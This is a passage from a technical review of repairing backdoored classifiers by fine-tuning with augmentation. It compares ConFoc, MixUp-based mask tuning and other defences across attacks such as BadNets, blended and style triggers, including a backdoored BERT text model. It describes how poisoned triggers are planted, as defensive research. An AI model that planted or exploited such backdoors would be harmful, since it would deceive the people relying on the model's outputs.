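Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava tested repair by style transfer against an attacker who had prepared for it. They added the white square to the attacker's traffic signs, restyled the images and used them as the poisoned examples. They chose a style that the defender would later use in the repair, and describe this as the best case for the attacker. The repair reduced the ASR from 100% to 0%, with a recovery accuracy of 97.9%.

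This choice of style may have helped the defender instead. The poisoned model could have associated the target class with the square, the style or both. If it relied on the style, the repair would quickly break that association, because the repair data would include correctly labelled clean signs in the same style. A style that the defender doesn't have would be a harder test. However, a model that has seen the square in the defender's style might recognise it more reliably during and after the repair, which is presumably the threat this choice was meant to test.

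ConFoc also removed five other variants of the BadNets trigger:

- a larger white square;
- a square of random pixels;
- four marks used together;
- four separate marks with the same target class;
- four separate marks, each with its own target class.

The ASR was 0% in every case, and recovery accuracy was at least 97.2%. But these results don't show that the repair needed styles. Plain fine-tuning had reduced the original square's ASR to 0% with every size of clean set, and Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava don't report plain fine-tuning for these variants.

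The trigger can also be a style instead of a square. *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (2020) trains a generator to transfer the style of a chosen set of images to any input, and uses the restyled inputs as poisoned examples. The attacker then repeatedly trains the model not to rely on simple features of the trigger, until the backdoor depends on more abstract features spread over many neurons. ConFoc's test with styled squares doesn't cover this attack. Restyling might work unusually well against it, because it varies the property that the attacker uses. It is harder to guess whether a few arbitrary styles would affect the more abstract features.

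### The best number of styles

Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava repeated the repairs with about two thirds and one third of the images, then picked the best model for each attack and clean-set size. The table gives the number of styles used to repair each of these models. The content images count as one style, so 7 means six transferred styles plus the content images.

| Attack | Largest clean set | Middle | Smallest |
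|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Square | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Watermark | 5 | 2 | 3 |

They conclude that the number of styles needed is unrelated to the size of the clean set. Their explanation is that some combinations of content and style add noise to the training data, so results don't improve steadily as the defender adds styles.

The table does support the narrower claim that smaller sets didn't need more styles. For every attack, the best model from the smallest set used fewer styles than the best model from the largest. Its recovery accuracy was nearly as high, with a difference of 0.5 points for BadNets, 0.7 for the square and 0.1 for the watermark. If more styles were needed to make up for scarce data, these models should have done much worse.

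Nine selected values can't establish the stronger claim that there is no relationship. If anything, smaller sets seem to have done best with fewer styles. Each attack allows three comparisons between a larger and a smaller clean set. Going from the larger set to the smaller, the best number of styles falls in six of the nine comparisons, stays the same in two and rises in one. Of the 54 ways to rearrange the values within the rows, five give a downward trend at least this strong, so such a trend would appear by chance about 9% of the time. That is too often for the trend to be convincing, but the result isn't good evidence for independence either.

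One of the nine values is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava say that the best model for the square with the largest clean set used four styles, which would make the first entry in that row 5 instead of 3. The accuracy figures they give for it are identical to those of the two-style model, so one of the two labels must be wrong. The dissertation repeats both labels. If 5 is correct, the row becomes 5, 3, 2 and the downward trend is slightly stronger.

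The best-scoring number of styles is an unreliable measure because, once the results level off, models with different numbers of styles probably differ by only a few test images. On 430 traffic signs, an accuracy of 97% has a standard error of about 0.8 points, or three or four images, so seven styles could easily beat five by luck. A defender would also care more about the smallest number that works well enough than the number that scores highest. Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava give this smaller number, two, only for their largest clean sets.

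### Some styles compared with none

In the same experiments, Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava also fine-tuned each backdoored model on the original clean images alone, for several passes, and kept the best result. This baseline allows a more informative comparison. The table shows recovery accuracy without and with styled copies, followed by the gain in percentage points, calculated from their published figures.

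| Attack | Largest clean set | Middle | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 92.45% → 96.75% (+4.30) | 82.68% → 97.27% (+14.59) | 82.94% → 96.09% (+13.15) |
| Watermark | 90.10% → 91.28% (+1.18) | 92.19% → 92.32% (+0.13) | 83.72% → 91.15% (+7.43) |
| BadNets | 96.51% → 96.51% (0.00) | 94.42% → 96.98% (+2.56) | 96.05% → 96.05% (0.00) |

Averaged over the three attacks, the gain was 1.8 points with the largest clean sets, 5.8 with the middle ones and 6.9 with the smallest. Recovery accuracy hardly depended on the amount of clean data when styles were used, but without them it fell by about ten points for the square and six for the watermark from the largest clean sets to the smallest.

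The best number of styles and the benefit of using any can therefore change differently as the clean set shrinks. One or two styles were enough for the face models with 670 images, but leaving them out did much more damage than with 2,000.

The pattern isn't uniform. For BadNets, plain fine-tuning was already about as good as ConFoc, so the styles made little difference. For the watermark, the gain nearly disappeared with the middle clean set because plain fine-tuning did better with 1,330 images than with 2,000. Less data shouldn't improve a repair, so this two-point difference probably reflects variation between runs, which makes gains of about two points or less hard to interpret. The other gains are much larger. The published percentages for faces are all consistent with a test set of 768 images, so the largest gain would be 112 images for the square and 57 for the watermark.

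Most of this benefit does not show up in the ASR. Plain fine-tuning left an ASR below 2% in eight of the nine cases. For the square with the smallest clean set, it left 0.16%, lower than ConFoc's 0.67%. Yet the plain model misidentified about one in six faces with the square on them, while the ConFoc model misidentified about one in 25. Styles greatly reduced the ASR only for the watermark with the smallest clean set, from 9.1% to 0.1%.

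When the ASR is already close to zero, the remaining errors are faces that the model assigns to some third person. The square may still cause these errors through what is left of the backdoor, in which case the styles helped by removing more of it. Or the model may just be bad at recognising faces with something unusual in the picture, and training on repainted faces may have made it more tolerant of distortion in general. That would also give the defender a better classifier, but it wouldn't count as removing a backdoor. Measuring how well a model without a backdoor recognises the same faces, before and after training on styled copies, would help to separate the two explanations.

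Styles also slightly reduced clean accuracy for the watermark, where it was 0.4 to 1.2 points lower with ConFoc than with plain fine-tuning. For BadNets, clean accuracy was slightly higher with ConFoc at every size.

### More variety or more training?

Adding styles also increases the number of updates, which Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava give as a reason for ConFoc's success. They write that with a larger training set, the model gets more updates per pass on images without the trigger and tends to forget the trigger. With four styles, each pass has six times as many updates as a pass of plain fine-tuning on the original images.

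Their comparison with Neural Cleanse, the defence that reconstructs the trigger, suggests that the amount of training matters a lot. For BadNets they gave Neural Cleanse the actual trigger, added it to 20% of the clean images and retrained the model for one pass. Recovery accuracy reached only 65.4% with the largest clean set, whereas plain fine-tuning for several passes reached 96.5% without using the trigger. They attribute the poor result to the single pass.

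For ConFoc and plain fine-tuning, the number of passes and the learning rate were chosen to get the best performance from each model. This makes the comparison fairer than a fixed number of passes would, because the plain runs could train for longer. But the settings aren't listed, so the number of updates each model received can't be calculated.

One pair of results happens to use about the same number of images per pass. For the square with the smallest clean set, the best ConFoc model used one style, so it trained on about 670 originals, 670 content images and 670 styled copies. That is about 2,000 images, the same as the largest clean set without augmentation. ConFoc reached a recovery accuracy of 96.1%, compared with 92.5% for 2,000 distinct originals. In this case, adding altered copies of a third of the photographs helped at least as much as adding the other two thirds. This is the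 study's best evidence that styles can substitute for clean data, but it comes from one pair of runs, which may have had different numbers of passes.

Researchers in neighbouring fields have separated these factors more cleanly, for example by keeping the batch size fixed and filling each batch with several altered copies of fewer images. A batch of 100 could contain 100 different signs, or 25 signs in four versions each. *Drawing Multiple Augmentation Samples Per Image During Training Efficiently Decreases Test Error* (2021) did this for ordinary image classifiers and found that several copies per image consistently improved test accuracy, even though the models fitted their training data more slowly. The suggested reason is that the extra copies change how much random variation augmentation adds to the gradients. Extra copies can therefore help without larger batches, but these models had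 no backdoors.

*Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) varies the number of altered copies per image from 1 to 16 in a single training pass, and separately varies the number of passes from one to four with four copies per image. In the first series, using 16 copies instead of one also means 16 times as much training. But one pass over 16 copies and four passes over four copies both use 16 training images per original, counting repeats, so comparing those two runs would isolate the effect of more distinct copies. A repair experiment could use the same design.

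A third approach fixes the total length of training and varies how often the clean examples repeat. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) does this for language models whose training data contain an unwanted trait. Some examples are known to be clean. The rest carry a prompt that encourages the trait, to make the model less likely to show it without such a prompt. When clean examples took up the same share of training, repeating a small clean subset led to less leakage of the trait than using a larger subset once. The experiment covered six set-ups with three runs each. However, it involved no augmentation, and preventing a model from learning a trait may differ from removing a backdoor it already has.

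### What the experiment left out

The three backdoors were not a very demanding test. Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava excluded blended triggers, arguing that the attacker would have to manipulate images at test time rather than just put a sticker on an object. The blended trigger was the one that resisted plain fine-tuning in all three papers compared earlier. If plain fine-tuning already brings the ASR close to zero, an experiment can't show how many styles it takes to remove a more resistant backdoor.

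The clean sets also covered only a threefold range of sizes. The smallest had about 27 images per class for the traffic signs and 17 for the faces, so we can't infer from these results what happens with one or two images per class, where a defender would have most reason to rely on augmentation. The variety of the traffic signs may have shrunk by less than a factor of three. The three clean-set sizes correspond exactly to three, two and one of the 30 photographs of each sign. If that is how Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava reduced the set, the smallest one still showed every physical sign in the largest. The original training data also included other photographs of all these signs.

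A real defender, who can measure only clean accuracy, couldn't select the best model this way. The selection also favours ConFoc somewhat, because its candidate models varied in the number of styles as well as in training settings. This advantage is unlikely to explain a gain of 14 points, but it could explain a gain of one point.

They report no repeated runs either. Repeated runs matter most for small clean sets, where Dunnett and colleagues saw their results vary most. Dunnett and colleagues also found that the less effective of two versions of their repair was more sensitive to losing data. A single run with the smallest clean set is therefore the least reliable part of a comparison like ConFoc's, and also the part that matters most for deciding whether a smaller clean set needs more styles.

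### Later experiments

No later study appears to vary the size of the clean set and the number of augmentation styles together. In DeepSweep, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned all their models on 10,000 clean images with the same six augmentation functions, so the paper doesn't show the effect of changing either number. *Perturb and Recover* (2024) repairs CLIP, a model that links images with text. It varies both factors, but in separate experiments.

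In the augmentation experiment, a single kind of augmentation gave good accuracy and removed much of the backdoor, and combining several kinds improved the results further. In the clean-data experiment, more images improved both accuracy and removal, but the repair was already effective with 100,000 images against a patch trigger and 50,000 against blended triggers, out of 250,000 in the full clean set. Neither experiment shows whether a second or third kind of augmentation helps a defender with 50,000 images more than one with 250,000, which is the question ConFoc's results raise.

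A small experiment could answer this question. It would use clean sets of 50, 200, 800 and 3,200 images, each with zero, one, two, four and eight augmentation styles, for 20 combinations. Five random clean sets for each combination would make 100 repairs per attack. Every repair should use the same number of updates, so that the runs with no styles show the effect of further training alone. The attacks should include at least one that plain fine-tuning usually fails to remove, such as the blended trigger.

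## Do more augmentations keep helping, or do they add noise?

Extra augmentation can keep improving a repaired model's clean accuracy well after it has stopped doing much to the backdoor. How soon it becomes harmful depends on what the defender adds. Someone repairing the sign classifier with darkened copies of clean signs could do any of the following:

- add a style, for instance by also making blurred copies;
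- make the change stronger, by darkening the signs further;
- stack several changes on one copy, so that a sign is darkened, rotated and then blurred;
- make more copies of each sign in the same style, each darkened by a different random amount.

### Four ways to alter a sentence

The most direct evidence on adding styles comes from text. Zhang, Chen and Huang (2024), in *Harnessing dynamic heterogeneous redundancy to empower deep learning safety and security*, used a BadNets attack to backdoor BERT, a language model that they had trained as a classifier. They then fine-tuned the model on clean text with up to four augmentation methods. Their example sentence is "A sad, superior human comedy played out on the back roads of life", and the methods change it as follows:

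- Synonym replacement turns "sad" into "lamentable".
- Random insertion adds the word "funniness" before "the back roads".
- Random swapping produces "on roads back the of life".
- Random deletion removes "played".

The table gives the ASR, followed by clean accuracy, for three tasks. In SST-2, the classifier labels a sentence from a film review as positive or negative. In OLID2, it labels a message as offensive or not, and in AG News, it assigns a news item to one of four topics.

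| | SST-2 | OLID2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 100%, 91.6% | 100%, 80.7% | 100%, 94.2% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 16.5%, 62.5% | 18.3%, 61.3% | 19.2%, 60.8% |
| One method | 16.8%, 63.0% | 17.8%, 63.1% | 18.8%, 65.5% |
| Two methods | 15.5%, 66.6% | 16.8%, 67.9% | 18.3%, 68.6% |
| Three methods | 14.6%, 73.5% | 16.1%, 71.2% | 17.4%, 72.7% |
| Four methods | 13.9%, 81.6% | 15.0%, 80.6% | 16.9%, 78.8% |

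Most of the drop in ASR came from plain fine-tuning, which lowered it by 83.5 points on SST-2. Adding all four augmentation methods lowered it by another 2.6. The four methods also raised clean accuracy by 18 to 19 points on each task, but this mostly recovered accuracy lost during fine-tuning. On SST-2, fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy by 29 points, and the four methods restored 19 of them. They restored nearly all of the loss on OLID2, but on AG News the model was still 15 points less accurate than before the repair.

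Zhang and colleagues attribute the damage to overfitting on a small clean set. The learning rate may also have been too high, since Sha and colleagues found that large steps damage clean accuracy in image models. If so, a lower rate might have preserved accuracy without augmentation.

Even the small fall in ASR may not mean that more of the backdoor was removed. In a two-class task, the ASR also counts ordinary mistakes, because any triggered sentence that the model misclassifies lands in the target class. The SST-2 test set has almost equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, so we can roughly estimate the error rate for each class. After plain fine-tuning, the model misclassified 37.5% of clean sentences overall, but only 16.5% of triggered sentences from the non-target class. Unless the trigger made sentences easier to classify, the model must have misclassified at least 58% of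 clean sentences from the target class. It was assigning too few sentences to that class, and this alone would lower the ASR. With all four methods, the corresponding error rate for the target class is about 23%. The augmentation made the classifier much better balanced, but that is little evidence that it removed more of the backdoor.

The rows differ in more than the number of augmentation methods. Zhang and colleagues list five times as many training sentences with augmentation as without, which fits one extra copy of each sentence per method. Adding methods therefore also added copies, and probably updates. They don't say which method they used alone or in what order they added the others. On all three tasks, accuracy rose most when they added the fourth method, so the benefit had not levelled off, but that method may just have been the best.

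The size of the clean set is also unclear. Zhang and colleagues give it as 5% of the original data, which would be 346 sentences for SST-2, but their table of dataset sizes lists 6,920 before augmentation, the whole standard training set.

In the same work, combining repair methods weakened the backdoor more than combining augmentations did. Zhang and colleagues repaired the model in three ways (fine-tuning, resetting some of the weights, and pruning followed by fine-tuning), then trained the original model on augmented text to imitate all three repaired models. Against BadNets, this left ASRs of 6.5%, 10.4% and 12.5% on the three tasks, compared with 13.9%, 15.0% and 16.9% for fine-tuning with four augmentation methods. Clean accuracy was lower on SST-2 and OLID2 and higher on AG News.

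### How an addition does harm

Some added augmentations make the original label wrong. For example, deleting "not" from "not a good film" reverses its meaning. Replacing a word with a synonym can also make the label wrong. In the example above, calling a comedy "sad, superior" is a compliment, but a "lamentable" comedy is usually a bad one.

Stacking several changes on the same image increases this risk. Suppose each of four changes independently makes 3% of signs unreadable. If every copy gets only one change, 3% of the copies are useless, no matter how many changes the defender chooses from. If every copy gets all four, about 11% are useless (1 − 0.97⁴).

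Altered examples can also stop resembling anything the model will see in use, even when their labels are still right. For example, a reviewer is unlikely to write "on roads back the of life". Learning to classify such sentences may not help with real ones, and as the defender adds copies, the real ones make up a smaller share of the training data. If each style adds one copy of every example, the originals are half of the data with one style, a fifth with four, and about 6% with sixteen. The defender can keep this share from falling by drawing a fixed fraction of every batch from the originals.

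Milder changes reduce these risks but may also achieve less. According to *TA-Cleaner* (2024), an existing fine-tuning defence for CLIP has limited success against some complex attacks because replacing words with synonyms doesn't vary the text enough.

### Affinity and diversity

Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020), in *Affinity and Diversity*, proposed a measure for each side of this trade-off. They trained image classifiers without backdoors, using 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 and 223 on the much larger ImageNet dataset.

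Affinity measures how far an augmentation moves the data away from what a model already handles. Take a model $m$ trained on clean data, a set of held-back clean images $D$, and the same images after augmentation, $D'$. Then

$$\text{affinity} = \text{accuracy}(m, D') - \text{accuracy}(m, D).$$

An affinity of zero means that the model classifies the altered images as accurately as the originals, and −15 means that its accuracy on them is 15 percentage points lower. Some later work, such as *A Comprehensive Survey on Data Augmentation* (2024), divides the two accuracies instead of subtracting them. Diversity is the final training loss of a model trained with the augmentation, on the assumption that varied data are harder to fit.

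Neither affinity nor diversity predicts test accuracy on its own. Among augmentations with the same diversity, those with higher affinity did better, and for a given affinity, more diversity generally helped. Several successful augmentations had quite low affinity. For example, rotating half of the images by 45 degrees had an affinity below −15 points but raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by more than two points over a baseline of 89.7%. High diversity can't be the only goal, because the easiest way to maximise the training loss is to erase the images.

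How often an augmentation is applied also matters. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues rotated CIFAR-10 images by 60 degrees with probabilities from 10% to 90%. As the probability rose, affinity fell steadily, while test accuracy rose and then fell. *DivAug* (2021) also found some trade-off between diversity and affinity, and suggests there may be a best compromise between them.

Two of their other experiments are relevant to how a defender should use the copies. In one, they altered every training image once, in advance, and trained only on the altered versions. This kept the number of distinct images the same, and almost every augmentation gave lower accuracy than no augmentation. The few exceptions were within the margin of error. The same augmentations did better when the software generated a new random version of each image at every pass. Augmentation therefore helped only when it supplied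 more distinct examples.

In the other experiment, they switched the augmentation off partway through training. Turning every image upside down throughout training lowered accuracy by almost 50%, but doing so for only the first third left final accuracy slightly above the baseline. They mention, without showing the results, that both the impact of augmentation and the gain from switching it off tended to be larger with training sets of 1,024 to 16,384 images. Many clean sets fall in that range.

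A defender could copy this by ending the repair with a few passes over unaltered clean examples. This is safe in the two-weight model because clean signs leave the backdoor's weight $b$ unchanged. The defender would need to test whether it is equally safe in a real network.

Affinity can be misleading in a repair, because the defender can only measure it on a backdoored model. In the two-weight model, random noise with variance 1 on the trigger feature makes the backdoored classifier misclassify 34% of clean signs, for an affinity of −34 points. Noise with variance 0.01 has an affinity of almost zero, but the stronger noise repairs the model about 85 times as fast. The stronger noise has a low affinity because it sets off the backdoor, and it would have no effect on a classifier with $b = 0$.

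Rejecting every style with low affinity could therefore rule out the ones that work. DeepSweep's search carried this risk because it discarded functions that reduced a backdoored model's accuracy below 70%.

### Which weights does an augmentation shrink?

Lin, Kaushik and colleagues (2022), in *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation*, analysed linear models, where it is possible to calculate how a random change to the inputs affects what the model learns. The central step is short. Let the model predict $\theta^\top x$ for an input $x$, and let the augmentation replace $x$ with a random $\tilde{x}$ whose average is $x$ and whose covariance matrix is $C$. The expected squared error is then

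$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - \theta^\top \tilde{x})^2\big] = (y - \theta^\top x)^2 + \theta^\top C\,\theta.$$

The first term is the ordinary error. The second is a penalty on the weights, and the augmentation determines which weights it falls on.

Random noise of variance $v$ on every feature gives the penalty $v\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, which treats all weights alike and matches Bishop's result. Random masking behaves differently. If it sets each feature to zero with probability $q$ and scales up the features that remain so that the average is unchanged, the penalty on weight $j$ is

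$$\frac{q}{1-q}\,x_j^2\,\theta_j^2,$$

averaged over the data. Features that take large values get a large penalty, and features that are always zero get none.

This is bad news for masking as a way to remove a backdoor. In the two-weight model with $q = 0.2$, masking penalises the useful weight $a$ with a strength of 0.25 and doesn't touch $b$, because the trigger feature $t$ is 0 on every clean sign. It is an example of a style that costs accuracy and does nothing to the backdoor. (The formula is for squared error, but the logistic loss gives the same result for $b$, since masking leaves $t$ at 0. Pasting black squares onto real photographs is also different, because a black square might resemble the trigger.)

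Lin and colleagues describe such effects using the data's spectrum, which is how much the data vary along each direction. Noise adds the same amount of variation to every direction, while masking tends to even out the variation across directions. Augmentation improves predictions if it reduces variance by more than it adds bias. Variance is the error that comes from which examples happen to be in the training set, and bias is the systematic error that the penalty introduces.

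They find that this usually works well in classification, where a biased score does no harm as long as the right class still scores highest. It often works badly when a model with more weights than examples predicts a number. A small clean set leaves more variance to remove, which would fit the larger, though uneven, gains from styles in ConFoc's smaller sets. But the theory concerns models trained from scratch, while a repair starts from weights that an attacker has chosen. The theory is more useful as a warning that two augmentations of similar strength can act on entirely different weights.

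### How many styles does it take to disturb a trigger?

Adding styles hedges against an unknown trigger, but each new style may help less than the last. Suppose, for illustration, that each style independently has a probability of 0.5 of disturbing the trigger feature. The chance that at least one of $k$ styles disturbs it is then $1 - 0.5^k$, so each new style raises that chance by half as much as the one before.

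| Styles | Chance that at least one disturbs the trigger | Added by the last style |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 points |
| 2 | 75% | 25 points |
| 4 | 94% | 6 points |
| 8 | 99.6% | 0.4 points |

Now suppose that each style also lowers clean accuracy by half a point. The second style adds 25 points of coverage, but the eighth adds less than half a point, which is less than the clean accuracy it takes away.

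The least realistic assumption here is that the styles succeed or fail independently. For example, half of all attackers might use colour triggers and half might use patches, while the defender's four styles are all colour filters, which disturb only colour triggers. Each filter would then have a 50% chance of disturbing an unknown trigger, but the four together would also have a 50% chance, rather than the 94% expected if they were independent. Replacing one of them with a style that disturbs patches would raise the chance to 100%. Three of DeepSweep's six functions were versions of a median filter, so they probably succeed and fail together. This may be one reason using six functions at test time did no better than using three.

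The probability also depends on the attacker. An attacker who knows which augmentation styles defenders commonly use can choose a trigger that none of those styles affects, and then adding more augmentations of the same kind doesn't help.

Repair also slows down when only some of the copies disturb the trigger feature. If only one of four styles affects $t$ and the copies are shared equally among them, the pull on $b$ is a quarter as strong on average, so repairing the two-weight model takes about four times as many steps as with the right style alone. With one useful style in sixteen, it takes about sixteen times as many. A defender who adds styles without training for longer may weaken the effect of the one that was working. Stacking the styles avoids this because every copy then includes the useful change, but it leads to more wrong labels.

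### Checking a new style without the trigger

A new style is worth adding if it changes something the existing styles don't, keeps the labels correct, and barely lowers clean accuracy for the same length of training. These conditions rarely justify a fifth colour filter but often justify a first geometric change. A repair can also deliberately rely on a single augmentation, as *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2024) does with MixUp.

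The defender can check most of this with clean data:

1. Look at a few dozen altered examples and see whether a person would still give them the original label. This takes minutes and catches the worst styles.
2. Measure the style's affinity on held-back examples, and note which classes the wrong answers fall into. If altered signs of every kind end up as "speed limit", the style may be setting off a backdoor, and is then worth keeping despite its low affinity. There can be innocent explanations, such as one class containing most of the dark photographs.
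3. Repair the model with and without the style, using the same number of updates, and compare clean accuracy. Small clean sets make this comparison imprecise.

None of these steps measures whether the backdoor is gone. To test the repair on known triggers, the defender can use the clean set to plant several in a copy of the suspect model, apply the repair with and without the new style, and measure ASR and recovery accuracy in each case. The triggers should differ in kind, for instance a patch, a faint blend, a colour shift and a slight warp.

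Zhang and colleagues repair a backdoored image model by planting their own triggers. They attack every class with these triggers and then train the model to ignore them, hoping that the weight changes will also disable the unknown backdoor. They report that this almost eliminated three attacks on CIFAR-10.

A rehearsal tests augmentation styles only against the kinds of trigger the defender thought of. A backdoor added by brief fine-tuning on a few hundred images may also be easier to remove than one present throughout the original training. Defenders can therefore use a rehearsal to rule out poor styles, but a style that succeeds may still fail on the real backdoor.

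## Can augmented, synthetic or unrelated data replace clean data?

A defender uses clean data to weaken the backdoor, to keep the model accurate on ordinary inputs, and to check the result. Augmented, synthetic or unrelated data can often weaken the backdoor, but it is worse at preserving accuracy, and almost nothing can replace clean data for checking the result.

### How many images is an augmentation worth?

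Augmentation varies the examples the defender already has, so its value depends on how much those examples leave out. For instance, darkening a photo of a stop sign gives the model the same sign in different light, but not a sign of another design or one with a branch in front of it.

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, express this value as a number of images. They trained classifiers from scratch on training sets of different sizes, with and without augmentation. To each series of accuracies they fitted a curve of the form $f(x) = ax^{-c} + b$, where $x$ is the number of distinct images. An augmentation is then worth

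$$v(x) = f_{\text{ref}}^{-1}\big(f_{\text{aug}}(x)\big) - x$$

extra images, where $f_{\text{aug}}$ is the curve with the augmentation and $f_{\text{ref}}$ the curve without it. Suppose that 1,000 signs with augmentation give an accuracy of 85%, and that it takes 2,500 signs to reach 85% without it. The augmentation is worth 1,500 signs.

This exchange rate changes with the size of the dataset. Geiping and colleagues used CINIC-10, a larger dataset similar to CIFAR-10, with about 200,000 images. One of their augmentations, TrivialAug, applies a transformation picked at random from a list of 14, along with mirroring and cropping. With 50,000 real images, it helped as much as adding about 100,000 more real images, but this benefit fell quickly as the dataset grew. Mirroring alone helped less at its peak but kept helping up to about 350,000 images, a figure extrapolated beyond the size of the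 dataset. TrivialAug produces more varied images, which helps when data are scarce, but many of them look unlike real ones, which hurts once there are enough real images.

These numbers don't apply directly to repairing a backdoored model, because most clean sets hold a few hundred or a few thousand images and the model already classifies ordinary images well. But the trend fits ConFoc's results, where styles helped more, on average, with the smaller clean sets.

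How many clean images an augmentation can replace also depends on the test. Geiping and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 images with added corruptions, strong augmentations helped more than any number of additional ordinary images. Triggered images are also unlike anything in a clean set. In the two-weight model, adding clean signs never changes the backdoor's weight $b$, but randomly varying the trigger feature $t$ removes the backdoor. An augmentation that improves accuracy only as much as a limited number of clean images can therefore remove a backdoor that no number of clean images would remove.

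Augmentation may also help without imitating the trigger. Geiping and colleagues found that it makes the gradients noisier and leads training to flatter regions, where small changes to the weights change the loss less. FT-SAM is designed to find such regions. Geiping and colleagues studied models without backdoors, so it is only a guess that this effect helps remove them.

### Ten images, mixed and masked

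The repair that gets furthest with very little data is Neural mask Fine-Tuning (NFT), the MixUp method of Karim and colleagues. MixUp combines two clean images $x_i$ and $x_j$ and their labels:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j,$$

with a random $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 for each pair. Take a stop sign, a speed-limit sign and $\lambda = 0.7$. If one pixel is red in the first, with colour values (200, 30, 40), and nearly white in the second, (240, 240, 240), the mixed pixel is (212, 93, 100), a washed-out red. The label becomes 70% "stop" and 30% "speed limit". A model that gives this mixture a 90% probability of "stop" and 5% for each of the other two classes has a loss of

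$$-0.7\ln 0.9 - 0.3\ln 0.05 \approx 0.97.$$

When two images from different classes are mixed 70/30, the lowest possible loss is 0.61, which a model reaches by assigning the classes probabilities of exactly 70% and 30%. Ten images make 45 pairs, and each pair can be mixed in endless proportions, but none of the mixtures contains a new object.

With so few images, a model can easily overfit. NFT reduces this danger by leaving the weights alone and training masks instead. A mask is a single number that multiplies all the incoming weights of one neuron. Every mask starts at 1 and can't rise above it. In layer $l$ it can't fall below $\alpha e^{-\beta l}$, so later layers have more room to change. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the best values in one test, a neuron in the second layer keeps at least 29% of its strength and one in the sixth at least 4%. The full objective is

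$$\min_M \; L_{\text{mix}}(\theta \odot M) + \eta\,\lVert M_0 - M\rVert_1, \qquad \eta = \frac{0.0005}{n},$$

where $\theta \odot M$ are the masked weights, $M_0$ is a list of ones, and $n$ is the number of clean images per class. The last term penalises any mask for moving away from 1. It is 50 times stronger with ten CIFAR-10 images than with 500, because a defender with less data has less evidence that a change is safe.

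The table shows results for NFT with very small clean sets. The smallest set for each dataset has one image per class.

| Dataset and attack | Clean images | ASR, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, input-aware | 10 | 100% → 6.9% | 92.5% → 83.1% |
| | 50 | 100% → 3.7% | 92.5% → 89.9% |
| | 100 | 100% → 1.6% | 92.5% → 90.1% |
| | 250 | 100% → 1.5% | 92.5% → 90.8% |
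| GTSRB, Trojan | 43 | 99.5% → 7.3% | 96.3% → 86.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, Trojan | 200 | 100% → 11.3% | 59.2% → 48.5% |
| ImageNet, Trojan | 1,000 | 99.2% → 14.7% | 74.0% → 62.8% |

One image per class disabled most of the backdoor on every dataset but lowered clean accuracy by between 9 and 12 points. On CIFAR-10, going from 10 images (one per class) to 50 raised clean accuracy by nearly seven points and lowered the ASR by only three. MixUp replaces clean data much better for removing the backdoor than for preserving accuracy.

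Karim and colleagues also report recovery accuracy for six attacks on CIFAR-10. It was between 81% and 87% for five of them, but only 55.2% for SIG, an attack that lays faint stripes over the whole image. SIG's ASR was just 0.1%, so about 45% of the striped images were assigned to a class that was neither the correct one nor the attacker's target. This may be partly because the stripes obscure the picture.

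### What the MixUp theorem proves

Karim and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for MixUp's success. They start from an ideal loss, the loss on triggered images with their correct labels. A defender who could minimise it would remove the backdoor, but that requires the trigger. Their Theorem 1 states that the MixUp loss is at least as large as the ideal loss, so making the first small also makes the second small. This holds for any trigger $\delta$ whose length is at most

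$$\varepsilon = R\,c\,\sqrt{d}\;\mathbb{E}[1-\lambda].$$

Here $d$ is the number of input values, and every clean image has a length of at least $c\sqrt{d}$. $R$ measures how closely the clean images line up with the direction in which the model's score rises fastest. It is the smallest cosine of the angle between any clean image and that direction.

The theorem assumes two classes and a network whose score is locally proportional to its input, and it relies on a second-order approximation of the loss. The proof also assumes that the model's gradient for the trigger is no larger than its gradient for the image. Karim and colleagues justify this by saying that the ideal loss aims for a model that gives the right answer with or without the trigger, but that describes a model after a successful repair. A backdoored model responds strongly to its trigger, so the assumption is least plausible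 at the start of the repair, when the defender needs it.

MixUp would not repair the two-weight model. Mixing two clean signs gives another input with $t = 0$, so neither $b$ nor a mask on it would get a gradient. The theorem is consistent with this because it covers only small triggers. With $a = 2$ and $b = -5$, $R$ is 0.37 for a stop sign, and if $\lambda$ averages one half, $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.19, whereas the actual trigger has a length of 1. Making $b$ more negative lowers $R$, so the theorem covers fewer triggers when the backdoor is stronger.

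The bound also allows some errors on triggered images even when the MixUp loss is small, and that loss can't reach zero because mixed labels are uncertain.

### MixUp or fewer parameters?

NFT changes two things at once, the images and the number of adjustable parameters. To separate their effects, an experimenter would fine-tune all the weights with and without MixUp, and the masks with and without MixUp. Karim and colleagues report three of these four combinations, though not all with the same clean-set sizes.

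Fine-tuning all the weights without MixUp on 500 images left an average ASR of 6.0% over nine attacks, against 2.7% for NFT. Most of the removal therefore needed neither MixUp nor masks. Plain fine-tuning even reduced the blended trigger's ASR to 4.8%, although this trigger had resisted it in three other papers with five times as many images. Karim and colleagues used random noise as the blended picture, which may be easier to remove. On seven of the attacks, clean accuracy averaged 87.4% with plain fine-tuning and 90.4% with NFT. (For the other two, the table shows plain fine-tuning raising accuracy, in one case to 95.3%. That is slightly above their model trained without any poisoned data, so these entries may be errors.)

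In these tests with 10 or 100 images, MixUp mainly helped remove the backdoor. Training the masks without it left the ASR about six points higher than the full method did, with slightly better clean accuracy. The mask penalty protected accuracy, which fell by about seven points without it.

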